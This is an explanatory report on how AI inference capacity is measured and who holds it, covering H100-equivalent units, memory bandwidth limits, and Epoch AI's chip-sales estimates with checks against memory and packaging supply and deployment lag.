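# How much AI inference capacity exists, and who holds it

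## What is AI inference capacity, and what would it mean to count it?

AI inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer, a line of code, or the choice of the next advertisement in a feed. Inference capacity is the hardware that can do this work. At large scale, that hardware is mostly AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind. Google designs its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Amazon has a line named Trainium.

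An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training sets before the model is used for inference. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures the error, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights. Inference involves only the first of these steps, running the model on an input to produce an output while the weights stay fixed. In a language model, the input and output consist of tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word.

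Most of the world's AI chips can both train models and run them. Training includes a forward run, so a chip that can train a model can normally run it too, but some chips, such as Google's first TPU, can only run trained models. Jouppi (2021) explains that weights that never change allow hardware optimisations that fail in training, where the chip must also write new weights. Some makers still sell chips specialised for inference. *InferenceX Articles*, from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists Nvidia's Groq LPU and the chips of Cerebras and SambaNova, all designed for very fast responses.

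Inference capacity therefore has no fixed boundary. An operator can switch a chip between training and inference by loading different software, and companies do shift the balance. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Training can also include inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and the training program rewards the good ones. Generating those attempts is technically inference, though a company would ordinarily count it as training.

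### Potential, use and output

"Inference capacity" can mean all the chips that could run inference, the chips running it now, or the output those chips deliver, usually measured in tokens per second. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the use of computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval (the 5th to 95th percentile of the simulated values) of 1.25 to 2.19 million. All of it could have run inference. If OpenAI still split its computing power evenly between inference and other work in December, as it did over 2025, the equivalent of a little under 0.9 million H100s was running inference.

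Neither number determines the output, which also depends on the length of the prompts. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens could be produced by the 3.4 million GPUs in the GB200 and GB300 systems that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. It assumes they all serve Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion weights, at no less than 35 tokens per second for each user. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, the chips deliver about 20 billion output tokens per second. With prompts of 25,000 tokens they deliver 6 billion, and with prompts of 128,000 they deliver 500 million, a fortieth of the first figure.

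Software also changes how many tokens the same hardware can produce. NVIDIA claims that improvements to one of its software libraries raised performance on GB200 systems up to fivefold in four months for work that needs quick responses. That is a vendor's best case, but even a fraction of it would make a token count out of date within a year. Most estimates of capacity therefore count chips and weight each by its computing power.

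### The H100-equivalent

The usual weight is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the 1,979 trillion of one Nvidia H100. An 8-bit operation is a calculation on numbers stored in eight binary digits each. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimated shipments, uses the H100 as its reference because that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It compares chips by 8-bit operations because developers now widely use 8-bit numbers for inference and, at the major laboratories, for training.

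Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts Amazon's Trainium2 at about 66% of an H100, so a million of those make about 660,000 H100e.

The H100e is calculated from chips' specification sheets, and Epoch AI describes it as an imperfect proxy. Chips also differ in the operations they perform. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of FuriosaAI's RNGD chip, which uses a higher-level operation than a GPU does and gets more computation out of each unit of data. Inference poses a larger problem, because Epoch AI notes that H100e conversions are most accurate for training, where arithmetic is typically the bottleneck, and less accurate when a chip spends its time waiting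 for data.

### Arithmetic and memory bandwidth

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It loads the weights from memory once and applies them to thousands of tokens, so it does a lot of arithmetic for every byte it moves. It stores intermediate results in the KV cache for later use. In the second stage, called decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time. For each token it must fetch the weights again, along with the stored results for everything that came before, so it does little arithmetic for every byte it moves. Decode speed is therefore limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, measured in terabytes per second (TB/s).

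Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6 puts numbers on this. Stored at 4 bits each, the trillion weights occupy 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 GB200 GPUs has a combined memory bandwidth of 576 TB/s, so a single pass over the weights takes 500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s, or about 0.87 milliseconds, and an answer of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 passes. For a batch of *B* requests with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, the times on paper are roughly:

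- prefill: 1 × *B* ms of arithmetic, against 0.9 + 0.0005 × *B* ms of data movement
- decode: 0.5 × *B* ms of arithmetic, against 868 + 0.5 × *B* ms of data movement

With 100 requests in the batch, prefill, which processes the prompts, takes about 100 ms of arithmetic and 1 ms of data movement. Decode, which generates the answers, takes about 50 ms of arithmetic and 918 ms of data movement. A rack with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would process the prompts in about half the time but take just as long to generate the answers.

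Either memory bandwidth or arithmetic can limit inference, because operators use the arithmetic units' spare time during decode to run the prefill of new requests, a technique known as chunked prefill. The time for a batch is then whichever is longer, the total arithmetic (1.5 × *B* ms) or the total data movement (869 + 0.5 × *B* ms). The two are equal at about 869 requests. Memory bandwidth limits the rack below that number and arithmetic above it. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the crossover falls to about 130 requests. The limit therefore depends on what users send and how the operator groups their requests, and neither appears on a specification sheet.

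Real systems also fall short of both specifications. Epoch AI's model best fit 111 benchmark runs with chips reaching 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated bandwidth, though the second figure also includes the effect of time chips spend exchanging data with one another.

### The same chips by two measures

Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the H200, show how the choice of unit changes a count. In its analysis of chip exports, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes the H200 as "essentially a memory-heavy version" of the H100. The specifications below come from *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, a technical reference, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the same bandwidths.

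| | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| One million chips, counted by operations | 1.00 million H100e | 1.00 million H100e |
| One million chips, counted by bandwidth | equal to 1.00 million H100s | equal to 1.43 million H100s |

If one company has a million H100s and another has a million H200s, their capacity is equal in H100e. Yet the company with H200s could generate answers up to 43% faster wherever memory bandwidth is the limit. Counting operations can also overstate a difference. A GB300 rack performs 1,080 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, 50% more than a GB200 rack's 720 quadrillion, but both have a memory bandwidth of 576 TB/s.

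The two measures give similar totals for the world as a whole. Epoch AI puts the memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million TB/s, equal to that of about 21 million H100s. The chips sold by the end of 2025 total roughly 20 million H100e when counted by operations. Both totals appear to refer to about the same date. The choice of unit matters more for the rate of growth and for one company's share, which depends on the chips it bought.

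In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as operations. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. A count in H100e would have missed much of the increase.

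Tests of whole systems show even wider gaps. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, replays recorded sessions of coding agents to measure how many agents a system can run at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports results, promoted by Nvidia, in which a GB300 system supported 57.5 agents per GPU and an H200 system supported 1.4, a factor of 41. The GB300 GPU has only about 1.7 times the H200's bandwidth and less than eight times its arithmetic speed, even when the GB300's faster 4-bit operations are compared with the H200's 8-bit ones. Software and the links between chips presumably account for much of the rest. The test's minimum speed may also account for much of it, because an older system can meet that speed only by serving very few agents. Memory size matters too, since a chip must hold the stored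 results of every session it serves. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that agents' needs for arithmetic, bandwidth and memory size now vary so widely that no single kind of chip suits them all.

H100e remains the common unit because analysts can calculate it for nearly every chip. It measures how much arithmetic a fleet could do, which is only a loose guide to how many people the fleet could serve.

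### Owner, host, operator and user

Assigning capacity to a company is a separate task from counting it, because several companies can have a claim on the same chip. The owner bought the chip. The host provides the building, power and cooling. The operator runs the machines and controls which jobs they accept. The user is the organisation whose models or products run on them. Google fills all four roles when it runs its own models on its own TPUs in its own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and instead rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a newer cloud company that specialises in AI chips.

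A list of owners and a list of users will therefore contain many of the same chips. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, belongs to xAI, now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that xAI agreed in 2026 to rent all of it to Anthropic. That capacity now belongs in SpaceX's total by ownership and in Anthropic's by use, so adding the two lists would count it twice.

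Who counts as the user sometimes depends on the definition. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, on chips that Microsoft controls. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but has no operational control. Epoch AI considers it debatable whether to include this capacity in OpenAI's total, and estimates that doing so would raise the total by around 25%, and by at most 50%. Microsoft also acquires computing power from smaller clouds and rents it to its own customers, which further complicates the question of who the user is.

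Ownership can be just as unclear. A data centre known by a technology company's name may belong partly to a property developer or outside investors through a joint venture. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally in such cases, and when a laboratory rents chips from a cloud company, it counts them as the cloud company's. Counting them this way is useful for working out who could switch the chips off, but much less useful for working out whose models are running on them.

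### Why governments would want the count

A government considering limits on AI computing power, through export controls or an agreement with a rival state, needs to know how much exists and how much of it is held by parties it can inspect. A cap on five companies would cover far more of the capacity if they held nine-tenths of it than if they held half. Export decisions already depend on such figures. IFP calculated that unrestricted sales of the H200 to China would shrink the US advantage in computing power to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending on the scale of Chinese demand and how far developers adopt 4-bit formats. Part of that range comes from the choice of unit. No public register of AI chips exists that could narrow it. Manufacturers do not disclose exact sales for most chips and periods, as You and colleagues note, and developers rarely disclose which chips they have, according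 to Epoch AI (2026). Analysts have to infer the numbers from company revenues, chip prices, electrical power and press reports.

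## How are the world's AI chips counted from sales and shipments?

Chip makers report their revenue every quarter. An analyst who can find out how much of it came from a particular chip, and what buyers paid for each one, can divide revenue by price to get the number sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the institute does this for its AI Chip Sales database, which covers six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the Chinese company Cambricon. Nvidia publishes the most information, and its chips get the most detailed model. Epoch AI has less information on the other five, and it uses no revenue figures for Amazon and Huawei.

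### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia splits its data-centre revenue into compute and networking. Epoch AI mostly ignores networking, which covers the cables and switches that link chips together. Compute covers the chips and the servers around them, plus a little software and cloud rental. Software and cloud rental brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion in compute revenue in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95% to 99% of compute revenue and excludes the rest.

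It then splits what remains by chip generation. Hopper, which Nvidia launched in late 2022, includes the H100 and H200. Blackwell, which followed in late 2024, includes the B200 and B300. Nvidia doesn't publish a consistent breakdown, but it gives some figures in its earnings commentary. For example, Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue the next quarter. The H20, a much weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules on China, brought in about 13% of revenue while Nvidia could sell it.

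Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025, which ran from late January 2024 to 26 January 2025. Taking off 3% for software and cloud leaves $99.2 billion. Of that, Blackwell accounts for $11.0 billion and the H20 for 13%, or $12.9 billion, which leaves about $75.3 billion for the H100 and H200. The table divides each amount by the geometric mean of the low and high prices in Epoch AI's range.

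| | Revenue | Price range | Middle price | Chips sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3bn | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 2.67 million |
| H20 | $12.9bn | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.16 million |
| Blackwell | $11.0bn | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 0.75 million |
| Total | $99.2bn | | | 4.03 million | 3.58 million |

The Hopper revenue corresponds to 3.0 million chips at $25,000 each, or 2.35 million at $32,000. Epoch AI does the same calculation by quarter, and its January 2026 table lists 2.67 million H100s and H200s for calendar 2024. The estimates agree more closely than expected, given that the calendar year starts and ends a month before the fiscal year. The H20 count also fits analysts' estimate, reported by Reuters, of about a million shipped in 2024.

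Blackwell accounted for 11% of the year's hardware revenue and 21% of the computing power, because each B200 performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100. An error in dating the switch between generations therefore affects a total in H100e more than a total in chips.

Price is the hardest input to estimate, because Nvidia seems to have stopped publishing list prices for its flagship AI products. CNBC reported in March 2024 that analysts put the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, and in September the Financial Times quoted a SemiAnalysis estimate of $20,000 to $23,000. Some of the spread depends on what the sale includes. An eight-GPU H100 server sells for about 38% more than its GPUs alone, and when Nvidia sells the whole server, much of the difference counts as compute revenue. One 2023 article estimated that Nvidia-built servers brought in a fifth of data-centre revenue,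 in which case their non-GPU parts accounted for less than a tenth of that revenue. Epoch AI allows for these servers by widening its price ranges rather than modelling them separately.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A program picks a random value for each uncertain input, such as the price or a generation's share of revenue, does the division, and repeats this many times to produce the 90% interval. For the third quarter of 2024, the median is 791,000 Hopper chips and the interval runs from 676,000 to 930,000. Nvidia's intervals are fairly narrow. Most intervals in the database extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median, according to Epoch AI. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty that Epoch AI put into the inputs, so the true number can fall outside them if an assumption is wrong.

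### The test against Nvidia's own numbers

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell chips outside China up to October of that year. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the Blackwell figure is 3 million by the usual count. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers, 8% more than Nvidia's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwells, 15% fewer. These differences nearly cancel, so the model's total of 6.84 million is only 2% below Nvidia's 7 million.

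Rounding might explain the Hopper gap, but it cannot explain the Blackwell gap, because 2.54 million chips would be about 5 million pieces of silicon, and the head of a listed company is more likely to round a sales figure down than up. Epoch AI suggests it may have counted some Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue, or set Blackwell prices too high. It prices every Blackwell chip as part of a GB200 or GB300 system, but some customers bought cheaper versions.

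Neither error would need to be large. At the January table's prices of $37,000 for the B200 and $43,000 for the B300, the modelled Blackwell chips earned about $100 billion. If Nvidia actually sold 3 million Blackwell chips for that money, the average price was $33,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the B200. But the 300,000 surplus Hoppers account for about $8 billion. Moving that money to Blackwell raises the average to $36,000, about 8% below the model's average, and both counts then match Nvidia's.

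Huang's revenue figure fits less well. He said the 4 million Hoppers had earned $100 billion, or $25,000 each, while Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's accounts gives Hopper about $126 billion. Servers may make up part of the difference. The L40, a lesser data-centre chip whose sales Epoch AI rounds to zero, may also contribute, although one analyst forecast only $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales in 2023.

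The Hopper comparison is also a weaker test than it appears. The *Changelog* records that in January 2026 Epoch AI found a bug that had made its program use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's disclosed number. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions, which brought the count back almost to where it had been. Part of the agreement on Hopper therefore comes from adjusting the model to match Nvidia's number. Blackwell is the better test because Epoch AI did not adjust its assumptions to close the gap there. Using Nvidia's numbers for both generations would add a little under 0.9 million H100e, or about 4% of the world total at the end of 2025.

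### Designers that publish less

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, an American chip company that does the detailed design work and orders the chips from the manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. Google's spending on TPUs therefore shows up in Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom earned almost exactly $20 billion from AI chips and AI networking in its fiscal 2025. Its managers said about 65% of this, or $13 billion, came from custom chips, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion to Google. Other analysts estimate Google's share at $11 billion to $13 billion.

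Nobody publishes what Google pays for a TPU, so Epoch AI estimates the price from the cost of the processor, memory, packaging, board and testing. It then adds Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, which it puts at around 60%. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $2,500. This method gives a price of about $4,100 for a TPU v6e and $12,000 for the newer v7. One research firm put the v7 at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same spending, but The Information reported $12,000.

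The mix of TPU versions matters even more than the price, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts to estimate it. A v6e performs nearly five times as many operations as the older v5e but costs only about one and a half times as much. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions in January 2026 to have Google moving to newer versions faster, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5% and its estimate of their computing power rose by 36%.

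Epoch AI first used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were running at two sites built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. It then divided that number by a guess at the sites' share of all Trainium2 chips, which gave a total of 2.5 million. In a note to the January table, Epoch AI wrote that it was "relatively confident" of more than 2 million. On 5 February 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI cut its estimate to that number in March, a reduction of about 0.7 million H100e.

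Epoch AI still shows a version of the building-based calculation, which gives 1.9 million chips. Its 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million barely includes the real figure. A year earlier, Morgan Stanley had made a more accurate forecast from the manufacturing capacity that TSMC had set aside. It predicted 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for 2025, which matches Epoch AI's current figure for that year.

AMD reports revenue from its AI chips, sold under the name Instinct, together with revenue from its server processors. For 2024 it disclosed that Instinct had earned more than $5 billion, which can be divided by chip prices to estimate the number sold, much as for Nvidia. The January table lists about 480,000 Instinct chips for that year, equivalent to about 550,000 H100s. For 2025 Epoch AI has to guess Instinct's share of data-centre revenue each quarter, and its ranges are wide, at 25% to 40% for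 the second quarter and 40% to 53% for the third.

Epoch AI bases its Huawei numbers directly on other analysts' estimates, which differ. SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 Ascend 910B chips and 653,000 of the newer 910C for 2025. Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each, and the US Commerce Department put the total for all Ascend chips at 200,000. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis because SemiAnalysis's work is more detailed. It estimates 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, or 530,000 H100e with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Converted at the same rates, Bernstein's numbers come to about 390,000 H100e and the Commerce Department's to at most 155,000. Both fall outside Epoch AI's interval, which therefore understates how much informed observers disagree. Epoch AI warns readers of the January table not to take its Huawei intervals too literally.

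Cambricon publishes its unit sales, which totaled 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips meant for other devices. The remaining 110,000 are Siyuan 590 accelerators, each equivalent to about a quarter of an H100, for a total of roughly 29,000 H100e.

### Checking the count against memory and packaging

Most AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor, and CoWoS, TSMC's process for mounting the processor and memory together on one base. Both are in short supply, and analysts can estimate how much of each the world produces without using chip sales. A sales-based estimate must be too high if it exceeds the number of accelerators that the available memory and packaging could make. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists such a cross-check among the purposes of a second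 database, which covers Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for that database starts with supply. Industry reports put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, and Epoch AI assumes it rose by the same amount each month in between. For memory, it uses the total market value, which the memory maker Micron put at about $35 billion in 2025.

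The demand side begins with the modelled chip sales. Epoch AI moves each sale back by about eight weeks, because the maker uses up the parts before it sells the chip. It then adds the chips that Nvidia made without selling them. Reuters reported about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, and US export restrictions stranded another 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that April. Two formulas convert chips into parts, where the yield is the fraction of packages that come out working:

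- CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)
- HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

A B300 carries 288 gigabytes, for example, which at $15 per gigabyte comes to about $4,300 of memory before losses.

By this estimate, the four designers used about 87% of CoWoS packaging capacity and 90% of the HBM market in 2025. (A summary by Epoch AI gives over 90% for both.) Epoch AI's *FAQ* puts the probability that the designers' modelled demand exceeds the year's supply at about 0% for CoWoS and 5% for HBM. There was enough memory and packaging to make the chips that the sales model implies, so a large overcount for 2025 is unlikely. The margin is smaller in single quarters, and in the first quarter of 2025 modelled demand took up 99% of CoWoS capacity.

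The check is much less able to detect an undercount. The 460,000 Blackwell chips missing from the sales model would have needed $1.3 billion to $2 billion of memory at $15 per gigabyte. The four designers' modelled use leaves about $3.5 billion of the 2025 memory market unaccounted for, so there could have been enough memory for those chips. Others also bought some of that memory, and the component data cannot show whether Nvidia's number or the model's is right.

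Epoch AI compares its results with those of outside analysts.

| | Epoch AI | Other estimate | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 | JP Morgan |
| AMD, CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 | JP Morgan |
| Google, CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 | Global Semi Research |
| Google, CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 | JP Morgan |
| Nvidia, share of HBM, 2025 | 69% | 68% | TrendForce |
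| AMD, share of HBM, 2025 | 7% | 10% | TrendForce |
| Amazon, share of HBM, 2025 | 6% | 8% | TrendForce |

JP Morgan's higher number for Google covers all of Broadcom's custom chips, which may include some that Broadcom makes for Meta. The estimates otherwise agree well, but they are only partly independent. Epoch AI bases its demand figures on its own chip sales estimates and warns that any error in those estimates carries through. JP Morgan does not publish its method and may well have drawn on the same earnings calls.

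### The total and how fast it grows

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), which would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting servers and buildings. It was released on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The figure was soon out of date, partly because Nvidia had then published accounts only up to 26 October 2025. Epoch AI now estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, over 10 million of them that year.

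The rows of the January table, as Epoch AI had revised them by the end of that month, add up to about 18 million H100e. Completing the last quarter of 2025 adds about 3 million, and the cut in Trainium2 removes about 0.7 million, leaving a little over 20 million. The intervals for Nvidia's rows extend roughly 15% to 18% on either side of the median. If the price estimates for Nvidia's chips were wrong in the same direction every quarter, that alone could shift the world total by about 2 million H100e.

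Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic that uses the same H100e measure, divides the last quarter of 2025 among the five largest designers.

| Designer | H100e sold, Q4 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.96 million | 65.5% |
| Google | 0.98 million | 22% |
| AMD | 0.23 million | 5% |
| Amazon | 0.22 million | 5% |
| Huawei | 0.13 million | 3% |

Estimates of sales growth have come down. In January 2026 Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months (six to eight). In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months. Most of the difference comes from the periods covered, because the January fit included 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold as buyers rushed for the H100. In the January table, the increase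 from about 0.9 million H100e in the first quarter of 2024 to 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025 is also 2.5-fold a year.

Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since then, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

The newest figures are for Google's chips. Epoch AI reported in November that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s (H100e) and twice the computing power of the quarter before. If sales by all designers kept to the 2.5-fold trend after the end of 2025, they came to about 9 million H100e in that quarter, and the cumulative total had reached roughly 42 million by the end of September 2026. These totals are extrapolations, but Google's 2 million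 would be 22% of that quarter's sales, the same share as at the end of 2025.

### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI does not track every maker of AI accelerators. It believes that chips from the missing makers provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It bases this on limited research into each company, on supplies of memory and packaging, and on the expectation that it would have heard of another company as large as AMD. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, most of them probably older versions with a small fraction of an H100's power. Microsoft uses its own Maia chip but has said little about the quantity. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi3 accelerators in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper, but in mid-2025 it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory. Groq told investors to expect $500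 million of revenue in 2025. Cerebras has signed a major deal with OpenAI, but little is public about how many chips it has shipped.

Some chips from the six designers are missing too. Epoch AI has no estimate for Amazon's Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025. It counts AMD's, Amazon's and Huawei's chips only from 2024, though those companies were small makers of AI chips before then.

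The database excludes gaming and workstation GPUs, chips for self-driving cars, and the processors in phones and laptops. Nvidia earns close to 90% of its revenue from data centres, and its other chips are less suitable for large AI work, though many can still run small models.

Epoch AI's database counts a chip when its maker delivers it, though the chip may take some time to go into service. The world total therefore still includes chips that were later smuggled into another country or retired.

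## How many of the chips sold are installed and running?

Some of the chips in the sales total are still with server makers, in storage or in unfinished data centres, and owners may have scrapped some of the oldest. The installed base is the number of chips in service at a given date. Analysts estimate it by correcting the sales total for both effects:

- installed base = chips sold up to (date − deployment lag) × share of those chips still in service

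The deployment lag is the time between a chip's recorded sale and its entry into service. Of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million were running if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. The lag has such a large effect because sales are growing fast. Sales reached about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, so each extra week of lag lowers the estimate of installed capacity by roughly 350,000 H100e.

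The table below also shows a five-week lag and applies each lag to the extrapolated 42 million H100e sold by the end of September 2026.

| Deployment lag | Running at end of 2025 | Running at end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None (all chips sold) | 20 million H100e | 42 million H100e |
| Five weeks | 18 million | 38 million |
| One quarter | 16 million | 33 million |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 26 million |

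The assumed lag also changes each company's share of the running chips. Epoch AI derived OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e from the power capacity of the data centres OpenAI rents. That was 8.5% of all chips sold by the end of 2025, but about 11% of the chips running if the lag was one quarter and 14% if it was two.

### The wait between sale and service

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers a chip to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. The finished server then has to be shipped to its owner and installed before the chip can run. Epoch AI says installation can take weeks or months, but it doesn't account for the time the chip spends with the server maker.

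CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it. On its fourth-quarter earnings call, managers said they had put more than 50,000 Grace Blackwell chips (Blackwell GPUs paired with Nvidia's own processors) into service within weeks of getting access to the data centres. The two periods aren't directly comparable, because the second starts when the building is ready and so leaves out any time the chips spent waiting for it.

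Launch dates are another clue to the lag between sale and use. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave made GB200 systems generally available in February 2025, a quarter after Nvidia first booked meaningful revenue from the B200. CoreWeave deployed GB300 systems in July, a quarter after B300 sales began. These dates are for the first units of each product, and later units could have gone into use faster or slower.

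The newest evidence is Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), which covers the quarter to 25 October 2026, the first in which Nvidia shipped its Rubin generation in volume. Nvidia claims that hyperscalers brought the Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time they took with the older Grace Blackwell systems. Even a one-month wait leaves a lot of hardware idle, because Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for that quarter, or about $36 billion a month.

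A lag of about one quarter therefore fits most of 2025, though the largest operators may since have shortened it. The evidence all concerns Nvidia systems, which made up about two-thirds of the H100e sold at the end of 2025, and it comes from experienced buyers or Nvidia itself. A university or government installing its first large cluster could easily take longer.

### Unsold stock

Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, equal to about 30% of its recent quarterly sales. It had not yet delivered any of this inventory, so the total of 20 million H100e sold does not include it, and subtracting it would understate the installed base.

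The $21 billion is also hard to convert into a number of chips, because much of the inventory is almost certainly parts, unfinished products and other equipment. Epoch AI has to assume what share relates to GPUs when it estimates how much memory and packaging Nvidia used. Companies value inventory at cost, and Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. If the whole inventory were finished B200s, there would be 3.3 million of them, nearly three times what Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2025.

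The best count in chips is still the 700,000 H200s that Reuters reported, equivalent to 3.5% of all the computing power sold by then. There was demand for them. IFP notes that Chinese customers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, but Nvidia had not begun shipping them by the end of that month.

Nvidia's supply commitments are much larger than its inventory. They rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, and Nvidia attributes the latest increase mainly to multi-year agreements to buy memory. They are promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity, mostly for chips that have not been made yet.

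### Waiting for power and buildings

The sales total includes chips that buyers have in stock but haven't installed. This stock grows when a data centre is late. CoreWeave had about 590 megawatts (MW) of power in use and contracts for 2,900 MW in the third quarter of 2025, according to its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). A summary of the call by Alpha Spread (2025), an investor site, says a third-party provider had delayed some of CoreWeave's data centres. Managers blamed the construction of powered shells, which are buildings with electricity connected but no computers inside, rather than the availability of power.

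CoreWeave reported faster progress in 2026. It added nearly 500 MW in the second quarter (The Energy Mag, 2026) and more than 200 MW in the third. It then raised the lower end of its planned capital spending for the year from $35 billion to $37 billion because it expected to deliver capacity to customers sooner than planned (CoreWeave, 2026). By then it had more than 1,700 MW in use and 4,600 MW under contract. The difference doesn't measure idle chips, since a company can contract for power years before it buys the chips that will use it.

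Holding idle chips is also expensive. CoreWeave added 260 MW in the last quarter of 2025, enough for about 120,000 Blackwell GPUs. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, those GPUs would have tied up $3.6 billion to $4.8 billion if bought a full quarter early. Epoch AI uses this argument to justify a short lag for CoreWeave, and it should apply to most commercial buyers. But even companies that want to avoid the wait can be left with idle chips when a building is late.

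Prices also don't show how many of the chips sold are installed and running. Epoch AI reports that the cost of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) reports that CoreWeave raised prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter. Running chips are clearly scarce, but they would be scarce whether chips or buildings were in short supply.

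### Retirement

Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. It does not model retirements or failures, so it in effect treats every chip as still in service.

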